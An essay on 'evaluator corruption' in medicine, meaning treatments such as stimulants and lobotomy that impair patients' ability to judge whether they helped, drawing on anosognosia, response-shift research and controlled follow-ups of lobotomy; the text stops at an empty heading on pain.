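# Interventions that impair the patient's capacity to judge them

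## How a treatment can change the judge as well as the patient

Doctors usually find out whether a treatment worked by asking the patient. This is sensible for most of medicine, since a plaster cast or a course of antibiotics does not affect the patient's judgement. But a few treatments that act on the brain alter the faculties patients use to judge whether their lives have improved, such as memory or the capacity to worry. A patient who is satisfied after such a treatment may have got better, or may have lost some of the ability to notice that they have not.

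Adderall, a stimulant that many students take to work better, is a mild example. In *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts*, Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2012) gave 46 healthy adults aged 21 to 30 the drug in some sessions and an identical-looking placebo in others, without participants or experimenters knowing which was which. The drug produced no overall improvement across 13 measures of memory, self-control, creativity, intelligence and school-style maths and English. Participants also rated how much the capsule had helped or hurt their performance that day, on a scale from 1 to 100 where 50 meant no effect. On average, they rated the placebo 50.25 and the drug 55.18. The people who felt most helped were not the ones who had done better, as the correlation between felt and measured gain across the tests combined was −0.06.

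Five points on a scale of 100 is not much, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. People who had scored below the median without any capsule did improve on three of the measures. A year later, Ilieva and Farah (2013), in *Enhancement stimulants*, offered a kinder reading of the ratings. They surveyed 40 students who had used such drugs, and the students rated the help with energy, alertness and motivation about as highly as the help with attention. Perhaps users notice a real gain in their willingness to work. That would explain why students keep taking the pills, but it doesn't justify the ratings in the trial, where participants were asked about their performance on that day's tests.

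A treatment that makes people work harder can mislead them if they judge their work by how hard they feel they are trying. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) had people solve a packing puzzle (choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit) on one of three stimulants or a placebo. On the drugs, people spent more time and took more steps, but the sets they chose were worth less.

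*Evaluator corruption* is the general name for what happens when something changes the faculties of the person judging it, so that their verdict no longer tracks its benefit. The treatment has to cause the change, so a patient whose dementia may make them a poor judge of their hip replacement doesn't count. The change also has to stop the verdict from tracking benefit, and many changes don't. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* points out that psychiatric outpatients may see their symptoms differently after treatment because the illness has lifted or because they think more clearly. Such patients are probably better judges than before. Evaluator corruption can also lead patients to underrate a treatment. A drug that makes people gloomy may lead them to dismiss it even if it helped.

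### Placebo response, politeness and consent

A placebo response is an improvement, or a feeling of improvement, that comes from expecting a treatment to work. Researchers control for it by giving some people a dummy treatment and comparing the groups. This comparison doesn't correct for evaluator corruption, because only the active drug distorts the patient's judgment. The distortion therefore becomes part of the difference between the groups, which is where researchers look for the benefit. In the Adderall trial, ratings for the dummy were almost exactly "no effect", and the excess appeared only with the drug.

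People can feel a stimulant working, so a participant who senses that a capsule is active may conclude that it must be helping with the tests. That would be an effect of expectation, which can occur even in someone whose judgment is sound, and the trial's ratings can't separate it from a chemical boost to self-confidence. A better design for separating them varies what people swallow independently of what they believe they have swallowed. According to *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement*, Cropsey and colleagues ran such a trial with amphetamine and college students, and the drug itself improved only 2 of 31 subtests.

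A patient who is merely being polite knows that they feel no better but says otherwise to please the doctor. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, class this as a response bias, a tendency to answer on some basis other than what the question asks, distinct from a change in how the patient understands the question. Because the polite patient's judgement is intact, they may well tell the truth on an anonymous form or to an interviewer they don't know. A patient whose judgement the treatment has altered will give the same answer even anonymously, because they believe it.

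Incapacity to consent is a patient's inability, before treatment, to understand and weigh what the doctor is offering. It affects whether the patient can give permission, whereas evaluator corruption affects how reliable the patient's later verdict is as evidence. A lucid adult can agree to an operation that leaves them unable to judge its results, so a careful consent procedure does not make the later verdict reliable. Someone who is unconscious after an accident cannot consent to surgery but may be able to judge the surgeon's work well a month later.

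### A report is welfare passed through a faculty

The measurement problem fits in one line. Let *W* stand for how the patient is actually doing, and *f* for the faculty that turns this into a statement. The report is *R* = *f*(*W*). Treatment may change both, so with 0 for before and 1 for after:

change in report = *f*₁(*W*₁) − *f*₀(*W*₀)

The doctor observes the left-hand side, and wants to know about *W*.

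Suppose a patient's distress is *D* on a scale from 0 to 10, and they report *D* multiplied by *w*, the weight they give to distress. Before treatment, *D* is 8 and *w* is 1, so they report 8. The treatment lowers *D* to 7 and halves *w*, so they now report 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. Their reported distress has fallen by 4.5 points, but their actual distress has fallen by only 1. The other 3.5 points, (1 − 0.5) × 7, come from the lower weight.

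We can't tell this from the two reports. The same fall from 8 to 3.5 would appear if the distress had dropped to 3.5 and the weight had not changed, or if the distress had risen to 10 and the weight had fallen to 0.35. In the second case, the treatment would have made the patient worse, but they would still report an improvement. There are two unknowns and one observation, so we need evidence besides the self-report to determine one of them, such as a relative's account or a record of what the patient does all day.

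Minding distress less may be a benefit in its own right. If distress is bad only because people mind it, then *w* belongs inside *W*, and the patient really did gain 4.5 points. This seems right for some kinds of suffering. But worry also gets people to pay the rent and to see a doctor about a lump, and someone who stops worrying may stop doing those things. The formula doesn't determine which part of a change counts as welfare and which as reporting, so that has to be argued for each treatment.

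Treatments can impair a patient's judgment of them in several ways. Lobotomy, which cut connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain, reduced patients' concern. Twilight sleep, a drug mixture given to women in labour, took away their memory of the birth. Sleeping pills and tranquillisers lower alertness, so a drowsy person has to assess their own drowsiness. Cocaine, heroin and opioid painkillers cause craving, which is easy to mistake for approval. Deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through implanted electrodes, can leave patients elated and unaware that they have changed. The psychiatrist Peter Breggin alleges that psychiatric drugs cause a similar unawareness, which he calls "medication spellbinding".

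### Anosognosia

Neurologists have known for more than a century that brain damage can leave patients unaware of the damage. On 11 June 1914 Joseph Babinski described to the Neurological Society of Paris two women who were paralysed on the left side but denied that anything was wrong with it. He proposed the word *anosognosia*, from the Greek for "without knowledge of disease". Viader notes in *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?* that others had seen the condition before Babinski. In the 1890s Gabriel Anton had described patients who were unaware of their own blindness, deafness or paralysis. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* traces the observation back to Seneca, who wrote of a woman who had gone blind and kept asking to go out because the house was dark.

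Patients can remain unaware of their weakness even when it is demonstrated to them directly. Some patients, when asked to clap, maintain that they have clapped, according to the review *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*. Estimates of how often this unawareness occurs vary widely. *The neurological implications of metacognition* gives 10 to 18% of patients with one-sided weakness soon after a stroke, while *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* cites ranges of 20 to 44% and 33 to 58%.

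Why some patients don't know they are paralysed is still disputed. One explanation is that people normally discover a paralysis when they intend to move and no movement follows. If the lesion also stops the intention from reaching the brain areas that would compare it with the movement, the patient has no mismatch to notice. A rival explanation is that the ignorance is a defence against unbearable news. Babinski left open whether his patients' ignorance was real or feigned. Viader objects to the defence theory because many cases occur in alert patients with no psychological history that would explain the ignorance.

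Babinski also saw patients who knew that they were paralysed but attached no importance to it, a condition he called *anosodiaphoria*. In terms of the formula, the anosognosic patient's report omits the distress entirely, while the anosodiaphoric patient's report includes it with a weight near zero. Both patients will say "no" to a doctor who asks only "are you troubled by your arm?"

Patients who don't explicitly know that their memory is impaired may still show signs of it in their mood and behaviour. Hainselin and colleagues, whose work Viader's article includes, examined 36 people during transient global amnesia, a sudden, temporary loss of memory. Thirty-one didn't mention a memory problem even when asked about one. Twenty of them acknowledged it after failing to recall a story, but the other eleven still didn't. Yet the patients were anxious and low in mood, and relatives had noticed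 them worrying before they got to hospital.

A stroke caused the damage in Babinski's patients, but with the treatments discussed here, the doctor may cause it and then ask the patient to judge the result.

### Response shift and the then-test

People also change how they rate their lives without any injury to the brain. Howard and colleagues coined the term *response shift* in 1979, after a training course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the course had helped them. Howard proposed that they had learned what dogmatism looks like and now judged themselves by a stricter standard.

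Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, brought the idea into medicine and distinguished changes in standards, in values and in concepts. Vanier and colleagues illustrate each:

- *Recalibration*: someone rates a chronic backache at 5 out of 10, then passes a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same backache at 3.
- *Reprioritization*: after a crash that leaves lasting disability, friendships come to count for more in a person's quality of life, and physical fitness for less.
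- *Reconceptualization*: someone who has been through depression comes to include exhaustion, which they used to think of as physical, in what they mean by mental health.

Vanier and colleagues prefer to define response shift without reference to its causes, as whatever makes the observed change in a score differ from what the change in the thing being measured would explain. Statistically, response shift is present if knowing something else about a patient, such as that they have adapted to their illness, improves the prediction of how their score changed even when one already knows how much their quality of life has changed.

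Much of this change is healthy. The person who now cares more about friends than about running has arguably learned something, and their new rating may deserve more respect than the old one. A change in standards counts as evaluator corruption only when the patient's rating no longer reflects how much the treatment helped. Evaluator corruption can also occur without any change in standards, as when a patient has forgotten.

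Howard proposed the *then-test* to correct for recalibration. After treatment, patients rate how they are now, then immediately re-rate how they were before. Both ratings should use the same standard, so the difference between them should give the true change. An invented dialogue in *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* shows the test working as intended. Bill scored his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 after it. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6, which reduces his improvement from three points to one.

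Real patients do worse than Bill. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud while answering seven questions before radiotherapy, after it, and in a then-test. If the method worked as intended, patients would reason more alike in the two ratings they gave on the same day than in ratings given weeks apart. The opposite was true for four of the five aspects of reasoning that the researchers coded. One woman scored her current quality of life at 3 by comparing it with life before cancer, then scored her earlier state at 7 by comparing it with how she felt now. Only 60 of 162 then-test answers matched the original answer in both the period the patient had in mind and the description of how they had been. The sample is small and the coding took judgement, but the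 patients showed these inconsistencies even though their tumours were in the breast, bowel, prostate and similar sites, and none had received treatment to the brain.

If the treatment has altered concern or memory, the then-test fails for a more basic reason: the altered faculty produces both ratings. The patient whose distress fell from 8 to 7 while its weight halved would re-rate the earlier state as 0.5 × 8 = 4. Compared with the current 3.5, that is a gain of half a point, which is less inflated than 4.5 but still wrong, because distress fell by one point. If the treatment had removed concern altogether, both ratings would be 0, as if nothing had ever been wrong. If instead the weight is intact but the treatment has damaged memory, so that the patient recalls the earlier 8 as a 4, the then-test shows them getting worse by three points when they have improved by one. People with patchy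 memories also fill the gaps by inference. Vanier and colleagues describe the usual pattern, in which people who expect to have improved, but haven't, conclude that they must have been worse before.

A randomised trial doesn't remove the difficulty either. Paul and Healy, in *Transformative Treatments*, imagine psychologists who randomly assign students to be bitten by a vampire or left alone. Every bitten student later reports a richer life and no wish to go back. The trial establishes that the bite caused this enthusiasm, but not whether it satisfied preferences the students already had or replaced them with a vampire's, since both would produce the same reports. Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, apply the point to law, where a popular test of a policy is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". They argue that this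 test has no determinate answer for some decisions.

The vampire case is hard partly because Paul and Healy give no evidence of benefit apart from what the students want. In medicine, there is often other evidence. In the Adderall trial, researchers could compare the ratings with results from 13 tests, and a surgeon who operates on the frontal lobes can find out whether the patient went back to work or what the family noticed at home.

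## Lobotomy for mental illness

Surgeons used lobotomy to treat severe mental illness from the mid-1930s to the late 1950s. Egas Moniz, a professor of neurology in Lisbon, started the treatment in November 1935. He thought that mental patients were stuck on a few dominant ideas because the connections between their brain cells had become fixed, and that destroying some of these connections would free the patients from those ideas. His colleague Lima first injected alcohol into the frontal lobes and later cut them with a purpose-made instrument, the leucotome. By the end of January 1936 they had treated 20 patients, and Moniz counted 14 as cured or improved.

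Moniz judged the results of leucotomy very soon after the operations. *A Controlled Study of Leucotomy* (Robin, 1958) notes that he had followed the first patients for up to three months and the later ones for one. In *Prefrontal Leucotomy in the Treatment of Mental Disorders* (1937), Moniz called the operation "always safe" and the patients "well studied and well followed". But in the same year he suggested that the apathy a few patients showed might have preceded the operation, because they "were not very well known before". *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* (2022) notes that Moniz claimed the operation was safe without citing any adverse events.

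In the United States, the neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts operated on their first 20 patients between September and December 1936. They later developed an approach through the side of the head. As with Moniz's method, the surgeon could not see what he was cutting, so the cuts varied between patients and the instrument could hit a blood vessel. Freeman went on to promote a faster method, transorbital lobotomy, in which the operator stunned the patient with an electric shock and drove a pick through the thin bone above the eye. In the summer of 1952, doctors in West Virginia performed this operation on 228 patients in twelve days.

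American doctors had lobotomised more than 18,000 people by 1951. *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of physical treatments in Devon's mental hospitals, reports more than 10,000 lobotomies in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954. About 2% of patients died from the operation, most often from bleeding in the brain, and one pathologist's series included an equal number of delayed deaths within six months. Many survivors developed epilepsy, which early reports undercounted because it could take years to appear. In a British series of 327 patients with no earlier epilepsy, 36 had at least one fit after surgery, and 13 of those had their first fit two or more years later.

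### Concern, initiative and self-awareness

Lobotomists meant to change how much their patients cared. The Board of Control, which oversaw mental hospitals in England and Wales, wrote in 1947 that the purpose was to "break the connection between the patient's thoughts and his emotions". Freeman and Watts similarly believed that the frontal lobes gave people foresight and self-awareness, and that the thalamus, deeper in the brain, attached emotion to both. They looked for tension, apprehension, anxiety and agitation in a patient more than for any particular diagnosis. In the previous section's formula, they were trying to lower *w*, the weight that a patient gives to distress. For someone who spends every day terrified of something that will never happen, a lower weight may be most of a cure.

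But surgeons could not limit lobotomy's effects to useless worry. The changes listed in 1946 by the psychiatrist Strom-Olsen, whose patients Robin later followed up, included apathy, lethargy, lack of initiative, tactlessness, childishness, less affection, less sense of responsibility and a poorer sense of time. They also included irritability and aggressiveness, so the popular picture of the placid lobotomy patient fits only some of them. In *Open Minds* (1959), a doctor's column in the British weekly The Spectator, Miles Howard reported that another follow-up, by Partridge, had similarly found inertia, blunted feeling and reduced self-awareness. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* (2026) argues that loss of will, indifference, disinhibition and poor planning together undermined patients' capacity to make decisions.

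Early reports often missed the damage lobotomy caused. One British series of 50 patients, published in 1943, had "no record of any deleterious effect", although two patients had died. Rylander, who studied lobotomy patients in the 1940s, explained that a doctor could overlook the damage because patients might seem quite normal in the consulting room yet react to certain situations quite differently than they would have before. They had no insight into the change, and when asked whether anything unpleasant had developed, Rylander's patients always said no.

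The loss of concern could raise a patient's opinion of the operation by making the remaining symptoms easier to bear and the new defects easier to overlook. McLardy and Meyer, who examined the brains of lobotomy patients, found in 1949 that improvement correlated with the amount of frontal cortex the cut had isolated, and that personality change followed roughly the same anatomical pattern. If they were right, a surgeon could hardly have produced the improvement without the personality change.

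### The patients' silence

Stengel (1952), in *The Patients' Attitudes to Leucotomy and its Effects*, wrote that nobody had studied what patients thought of lobotomy, because there had been no practical reason to. Lobotomised patients did not spontaneously complain, even when the result was poor. Psychiatrists were so used to this that they had failed to see it as "an astonishing phenomenon". Stengel knew of no lawsuit over any surgical treatment of mental illness, even though the public had heard the arguments for and against lobotomy and many patients had left hospital free of symptoms but socially handicapped by the side-effects.

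Stengel thought the kind of illness might partly explain patients' silence about their lobotomies. Many had schizophrenia and remained out of touch with reality after surgery, so they might not have been able to form a considered opinion of it. But surgeons had also operated on many people with depression, mania or neurosis, and Stengel saw that schizophrenia could not explain their silence.

Rylander's observations suggest that patients did not complain partly because the operation left them unable to detect their own defects. That would be a fairly pure case of evaluator corruption. A psychological explanation is also possible. In *Denial of lobotomy as a continuation of the defense mechanism of denial*, Paganini and Zlotlow (1960) interpreted some schizophrenic patients' denial of the operation as a defence they had used before it. There is a similar old dispute over whether people who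 deny their paralysis are unable to recognise it or find it too painful to acknowledge.

The absence of lawsuits could also have causes other than damaged judgement. A patient in a locked ward had little chance of finding a lawyer. Relatives could have sued, but they had often given permission for the surgery and would have been challenging their own decision. Patients who had been miserable for years before the operation may have blamed the illness for whatever was still wrong. These possibilities make the absence of lawsuits weaker evidence than it first appears. Patients' answers to Rylander's direct questions are better evidence, since a patient could answer yes without a lawyer or any initiative.

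### Asking both patients and relatives

In 1950, Stengel published a follow-up of 330 of 345 lobotomy patients in the Journal of Mental Science, based where possible on separate interviews with the patient and a relative. Stengel concluded that either source alone could mislead. Patients could be unaware of a change that was obvious at home, while relatives could see how the patient behaved but had to guess how the patient felt. Elithorn and Slater also sought the views of both patients and relatives in a British follow-up in 1956.

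Of Stengel's patients, 200 had schizophrenia. About a third of these had left hospital, but only 22 (11%) were in full remission, and Stengel found personality changes even among these 22. Results looked far better in mood disorders, with full remission in 82% of patients with recurrent depression and 75% of those with manic depression. But these illnesses often remit without surgery, so we cannot tell from the percentages how much the operation contributed.

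John Pippard, a British psychiatrist, reported in the same journal in 1955 on rostral leucotomy, a more limited operation that cut only the lower part of the frontal white matter. Among patients who had improved, about 5% had a personality deficit after the limited operation, compared with 56% after the standard one. This is the best evidence against the idea that lobotomy helped people only by blunting them. If relief had depended entirely on personality damage, cutting less should have removed the benefit along with the harm, but Pippard's patients still benefited, mostly without that damage.

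Pippard's figures compare one operation with another. If many of the patients would have recovered anyway, both operations would have seemed to work, and the smaller one would only have done less damage. Robin thought that young British psychiatrists were especially likely to overlook this possibility. Their training moved them from hospital to hospital, so they rarely watched an untreated patient long enough to see a late recovery. Robin named Pippard's follow-up as an example.

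Pippard also described patients whom surgery had left elated, and whose poor judgement then seriously harmed them. Such patients can mislead a doctor more than apathetic ones do, because an apathetic patient may be lukewarm about the operation, while an elated one is likely to recommend it warmly even while making ruinous decisions. These patients would probably have counted as successes on a satisfaction questionnaire. To see the problem, the doctor would have needed to know what had happened to their money, job or marriage.

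### Freeman's files and letters

Freeman judged lobotomy by how well patients functioned and did not rely on asking them whether they felt better. *Interpreting lobotomy* (Raz, 2014), by a physician and historian who studied Freeman's correspondence, reports that Freeman recorded each patient's paid work or housework on a "life-chart" and counted anyone who could do useful work as a success, even if they did much less than before they fell ill. *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956* (Freeman, 1957) applied this kind of standard to 3,000 patients. Five to ten years after prefrontal lobotomy, about 70% of those with schizophrenia, 80% of those with mood disorders and 90% of those with neuroses were functioning outside hospital.

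Employment has an advantage as a measure because it does not rely on the patient's own account, which may be unreliable if they have lost the capacity to worry. But the same report gives reason to doubt that the operation produced these results, since the proportion functioning outside hospital was twice as high among private patients as among patients from state hospitals. Private patients presumably had more money, more attentive families and, in many cases, milder illnesses, all of which help people live outside hospital. Robin adds that Freeman did not say how many of the patients had been working or keeping house before surgery, so readers could not tell how much had changed.

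Patients and families shared Freeman's standard, which is the main point of Raz's article. One woman wrote that she had "calmed down quite a bit" and did her own housework except on Fridays, when someone came in to clean. A husband praised his wife's cooking and the lunches she packed for the children. A daughter described her mother's days of handwork, chores, meals, snacks and early bedtimes, and reported that she had become "a pretty reliable dishwasher". The daughter meant this as good news, but a reader today may accept her account and still find the life it describes bleak.

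Some families were grateful even when the outcome was disastrous. The father of a young man whom Raz calls Bert Langer wrote to Freeman in 1955. The son was still in an institution, and the surgery had given him epilepsy. During one seizure he had fallen on a heating pipe and burned himself badly, and a skin graft had failed. His parents were still thankful that he no longer suffered as he had before. When another patient died after a second operation, her sister thanked Freeman and Watts for their concern and was sure the patient would have thanked them too.

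These relatives had not been lobotomised, so the operation cannot have damaged their judgement. Raz attributes their gratitude to their relationship with Freeman, who answered letters for decades, gave advice on in-laws and marriages, and had been willing to try something when few other treatments were available. They may also have needed to believe that they had made the right decision. Since people with intact frontal lobes could approve of a terrible result, a patient's approval does not by itself show that the operation had impaired the patient's judgement.

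The father's letter also shows why relatives are not fully independent witnesses. Because his son had "no emotional reaction whatsoever", he inferred that the young man was free of torment. But relatives learn about suffering from facial expressions, complaints and behaviour, all of which a lobotomy can reduce. If the operation removed the expression of distress but left some of the distress, the family would in good faith report an improvement. Relatives' reports are therefore most useful for things they can observe directly, such as rudeness or a neglected household, and least useful for how the patient feels.

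A woman whom Raz calls Wilma Rogers does not fit the picture of the contented, blunted patient. Freeman performed a transorbital lobotomy on her in early 1954. A few months later she wrote that she felt like a spectator of a human life in which she could never take part. Freeman operated again that year at her request. At the end of 1954, aged 24, she wrote to ask when he would do the third operation and cure her. By then she had also tried barbiturates, stimulants, the new tranquillisers and psychotherapy with at least six psychiatrists. She compared herself to a prisoner who, unlike others, did not know the length of her sentence. She killed herself with barbiturates in 1956.

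Her letters describe her anxiety eloquently and exactly, and nothing in them suggests that two lobotomies had made her indifferent to it. She correctly reported that she was not cured. She was wrong only about what another operation would do, and that mistake need not have come from her surgery, since Freeman had encouraged the same hope. A doctor who took her request for more surgery as a sign of satisfaction would have been wrong, because she asked out of desperation.

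These letters are not a representative sample, because they come from people who kept in touch with the doctor responsible, and families who hated the result had less reason to write. They do show that patient testimony was only one part of the case for lobotomy, alongside the relatives' thanks, the doctor's own hopes and the patient's capacity for work. To learn whether the operation had helped, researchers needed to know what would have happened to similar patients without it.

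### Comparison with patients who kept their frontal lobes intact

Mental patients often got better without special treatment. In a 1937 report on 626 people with psychoses, half recovered or improved without it. Surgery also changed how other people responded to the patient. Robin describes how staff who had neglected a patient for years started paying attention when they saw a shaved head and a row of stitches. Relatives who had been told to expect an improvement were anxious to see one. Even advocates of the operation said that results were disappointing without careful rehabilitation, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from rehabilitation alone.

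A few studies compared lobotomised patients with controls, and their results differed widely. *A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients* (Friedman and colleagues, 1951) took its controls from patients whom doctors had selected for lobotomy but whose families had refused it. Freeman, Davis and colleagues did the same in West Virginia in 1954. In 1955 Powell compared 71 patients from the West Virginia programme, five years after surgery, with a different set of controls. The Columbia-Greystone project, run by researchers from Columbia University and a New Jersey state hospital, assigned patients in advance to surgery or to a comparison group.

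| Comparison | Who the controls were | Operated patients out of hospital | Controls out of hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, 1951 | Families had refused surgery | 37% of 254 | 2% of 100 |
| Freeman, Davis and colleagues, 1954 | Families had refused surgery | 37% of 228 | 2% of 202 |
| Powell, 1955 | Patients admitted in 1948, many with families who had refused | 31% of 71 | 52% of 71 |
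| Columbia-Greystone and a related project, 1956 | Comparison patients from the projects | 19% of 97 | 11% of 44 |
| Robin, 1958 | Matched for sex, age and time in hospital | 42% of 198 | 40% of 198 |

The choice of controls seems to matter more here than the operation does. Doctors had judged the operation suitable both for the patients who had it and for the controls, whose relatives refused it. But choosing controls by refusal sorts patients by their families, and a patient's chance of going home depends heavily on the family. Some relatives may have refused because they had lost interest or given up, and they would also have been unlikely to take the patient back. Robin ran statistical tests on the groups that Friedman and colleagues had described as closely matched, and found significant differences in sex, age, time in hospital and six of 26 symptom categories.

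In West Virginia the two groups also received different care. Doctors lectured the lobotomised patients on how to recover and held mass meetings with improved patients and their relatives. They preferred to send patients home within two weeks and urged families to tolerate a period of idleness, irritability and defiance. Of the 135 patients who went home, 50 were back within the year. The hospitals offered the controls no comparable programme, so the 37% reflects both the lobotomy and a determined effort to discharge patients.

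Powell's comparison had the opposite bias, against lobotomy. The controls had spent less time in hospital and their trial visits home had lasted three times as long, which suggests that they were already less ill. The 52% discharge rate for unoperated patients therefore does not show that lobotomy kept people in hospital. But researchers in one state had found that either 2% or 52% of unoperated patients got out, depending on whom they counted. With a baseline that uncertain, almost any result for the operated group could look good or bad.

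The Columbia-Greystone researchers tried harder to treat both groups alike. They gave everyone equally intensive rehabilitation and even drew blood from the controls to match the surgical patients' blood loss. But wherever a pair allowed a choice, they made the patient with the poorer outlook the control, which favoured surgery. Even so, the difference in discharges was small enough to be due to chance. They concluded in their final report that operated and unoperated patients "did not differ in outcome".

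### Robin's 198 pairs

Robin had worked at Runwell for seven years and had recommended a few of the lobotomies there. Robin paired each of the 198 lobotomy patients admitted by the end of 1950 with a control of the same sex and a similar age who had entered the hospital at about the same time and was still there on the day of the operation. When there was no exact match, Robin favoured controls who had been in hospital longer or had fallen ill younger, both of which make recovery less likely. Robin also assigned each control the partner's operation date, to count the months before and after it for both patients. The follow-up ran to the end of 1955, up to 13 years after surgery.

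After these dates, 84 of the lobotomised patients and 80 of the controls left Runwell for home. Of these, 42 lobotomised patients and 38 controls had never returned to a mental hospital. The operation did not lead to earlier discharge, delay readmission or shorten the total time that readmitted patients spent in hospital. Twenty-two lobotomised patients and 23 controls died in the hospital. The 20 women who had more than one lobotomy also did no better than their controls.

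For the patients who stayed, Robin used the type of ward as a rough measure of behaviour, from locked wards with night staff to open wards with access to the grounds. Both groups moved towards the open wards at about the same rate. Robin also had charge nurses rate the surviving inpatients from 60 pairs of patients with schizophrenia. The nurses received the forms through the psychology department and believed they were for an unrelated project, so they had no reason to favour either group. They recorded no difference in aggression, mood, speech, sociability or ten other aspects of behaviour. More of the lobotomised patients attended occupational therapy, but more of the controls had moved on to paid work around the hospital.

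Among patients with schizophrenia, more lobotomised patients than controls left Runwell, a statistically significant difference. More of them also came back, and by the end of 1955 about as many lobotomised patients as controls were in hospital. A shorter study could have missed these returns. If Robin had counted only first discharges, the study would have added to the literature in favour of lobotomy.

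Equal discharge rates may make the operation look better than it was. Psychiatric social workers assessed the patients who had been discharged and not readmitted. Of those they traced, 15 of 39 lobotomised patients and 18 of 22 controls had no symptoms. They did not trace another 15 controls, some of whom may have been doing badly, but even if all 15 were still ill, at least as many controls as lobotomised patients were free of symptoms. Fourteen lobotomised patients and 18 controls were as competent at work as before they fell ill. The groups are small, and the social workers could easily have known who had undergone surgery, so this is only weak evidence of lasting harm.

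The study was not randomised, and psychiatrists may have chosen patients who were more severely ill in ways that the hospital's records did not show. Robin compared the pairs with schizophrenia on many other features, including family history, work record, personality and behaviour on admission, and found them alike in nearly all, except that more of the lobotomised patients had expressed delusions and more had received prolonged narcosis, a treatment by drugged sleep. The sample was also too small to rule out an effect. With 198 patients in each group, a difference of two percentage points is compatible with a true advantage for surgery of about 12 points or a true disadvantage of about eight.

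McKenzie and Kaczanowski's 1964 comparison of 183 pairs over five years, published in the Canadian Medical Association Journal, also found no significant advantage for lobotomised patients. Two retrospective studies on different continents are less convincing than a randomised trial, but they make it hard to believe that lobotomy got many people out of hospital who would otherwise have stayed.

### What discharge can reveal

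Hospital discharge is a good test of Freeman's practical claim that lobotomy returned people to life outside. Discharges are easy to count, and a researcher's enthusiasm cannot change the date a patient left. They also do not depend on the patient's opinion of the operation, which avoids the most direct form of the problem, where the operation impairs the judgment of the person evaluating it.

Discharge from hospital is a poor measure of how lobotomised patients felt once they were home, because it often reflects other people's tolerance as much as the patient's health. The statistician and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose had warned of this in 1944, after finding that only six of 20 lobotomised patients were still in hospital, when records of similar patients predicted about 17. Penrose wrote that the change in personality might let someone live at home without being a cure in the psychiatric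 sense. Robin had seen patients become more demented but quieter, and therefore easier to live with. The Spectator (1959) objected to lobotomy on the grounds that relatives who gave permission for a patient who could not refuse might care more about good behaviour than about whether the patient was well.

Discharge rates could also miss a real benefit, because a patient who was less frightened but still unable to manage at home would count as a failure. Jenkins and colleagues (1954), in *Effects of Prefrontal Lobotomy on Patients with Severe Chronic Schizophrenia*, studied changes in symptoms because they believed discharge rates failed to capture them. They compared lobotomised patients with controls whose symptoms had been about as severe. Many in both groups improved, but the lobotomised patients did so more often, becoming less anxious, less withdrawn and less disorganised in their thinking.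 This is the strongest result in the operation's favour, and it fits what the surgeons were trying to do.

However, it seems to describe patients only three months after surgery, when they were still getting extra attention. In another small comparison, Medina and colleagues looked at 25 pairs about twelve years after the operation, and the controls were again mostly patients whose families had refused it. They rated 44% of the lobotomised patients as markedly improved, compared with 4% of the controls. But the lobotomised patients were significantly worse at sizing up and understanding a whole situation, and only one of them had left hospital. This suggests that patients who seemed better to observers may have lost some of the ability they needed to judge that improvement themselves.

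Robin's results also apply mainly to people ill enough to be in a mental hospital, as Howard pointed out in The Spectator. Only 16 of the 198 lobotomised patients had a diagnosis of neurosis or psychopathic personality. Someone living at home with crippling obsessions could have benefited without appearing in any count of discharges. The studies do not rule this out, but they give very little reason to believe it, since almost all the claims that such patients benefited came from doctors who had no controls.

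The lack of controls was a serious weakness in the psychiatry of the time. In the Journal of Mental Science in 1958, the psychologist Graham Foulds reviewed published studies of all kinds of psychiatric treatment. Authors claimed success in 83% of the studies without controls and 25% of those with them. Robin quotes an earlier count by Foulds with a similar gap. In one journal, authors claimed success in 75 of 76 uncontrolled trials and 8 of 23 controlled ones. In another, they claimed success in 16 of 19 uncontrolled trials and 1 of 12 controlled ones.

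Most of these treatments did not involve brain surgery. Spontaneous recovery, hopeful doctors and careless comparisons were apparently enough to make an ineffective treatment look good, and they would have made lobotomy look good even if it had left every patient's judgement intact. Damaged judgement removed a check on these errors, because patients can protest after most failed treatments, but Rylander's patients said that nothing was wrong.

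### Why psychiatrists gave it up

The controlled studies came too late to contribute much to the operation's decline. Snaith (1994), in *Psychosurgery*, attributes the decline to effective drugs, beginning with chlorpromazine in the 1950s, and to a change in how society viewed mental illness. Before those drugs, a psychiatrist with a ward full of agitated patients had few alternatives to lobotomy, and many of these, such as insulin coma, were also dangerous. Afterwards, a permanent brain injury was much harder to justify, because a doctor could stop a drug that did not suit the patient.

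The Soviet Union had already banned lobotomy. Its order, published in 1951, cited comparisons with controls and said the operation had no advantage over other methods and caused irreversible changes in the brain. In Britain, psychiatrists had largely abandoned the standard operation by the early 1960s because of its effects on personality. Many still thought it worked, and surgeons went on performing smaller operations that they hoped would preserve more of the patient's personality.

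## Lobotomy for pain

Surgeons also performed lobotomies on people whose main trouble was physical pain. Howarth and Gardner, in *Transorbital Leukotomy for the Pain of Malignant Disease*, trace the idea to doctors who followed up psychiatric patients and noticed that those with severe pain had become less upset by it. Operations on the frontal lobes then became a common last resort for pain. According to Melzack and Wall (1965), patients typically said afterwards that they still had pain but it did not bother them.

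A lobotomy patient who says the pain is still there but no longer troubles them may be right about both. Their report is therefore harder to classify than the denials of Rylander's patients, who said nothing was wrong when others could see that something was.

### Sensation and unpleasantness

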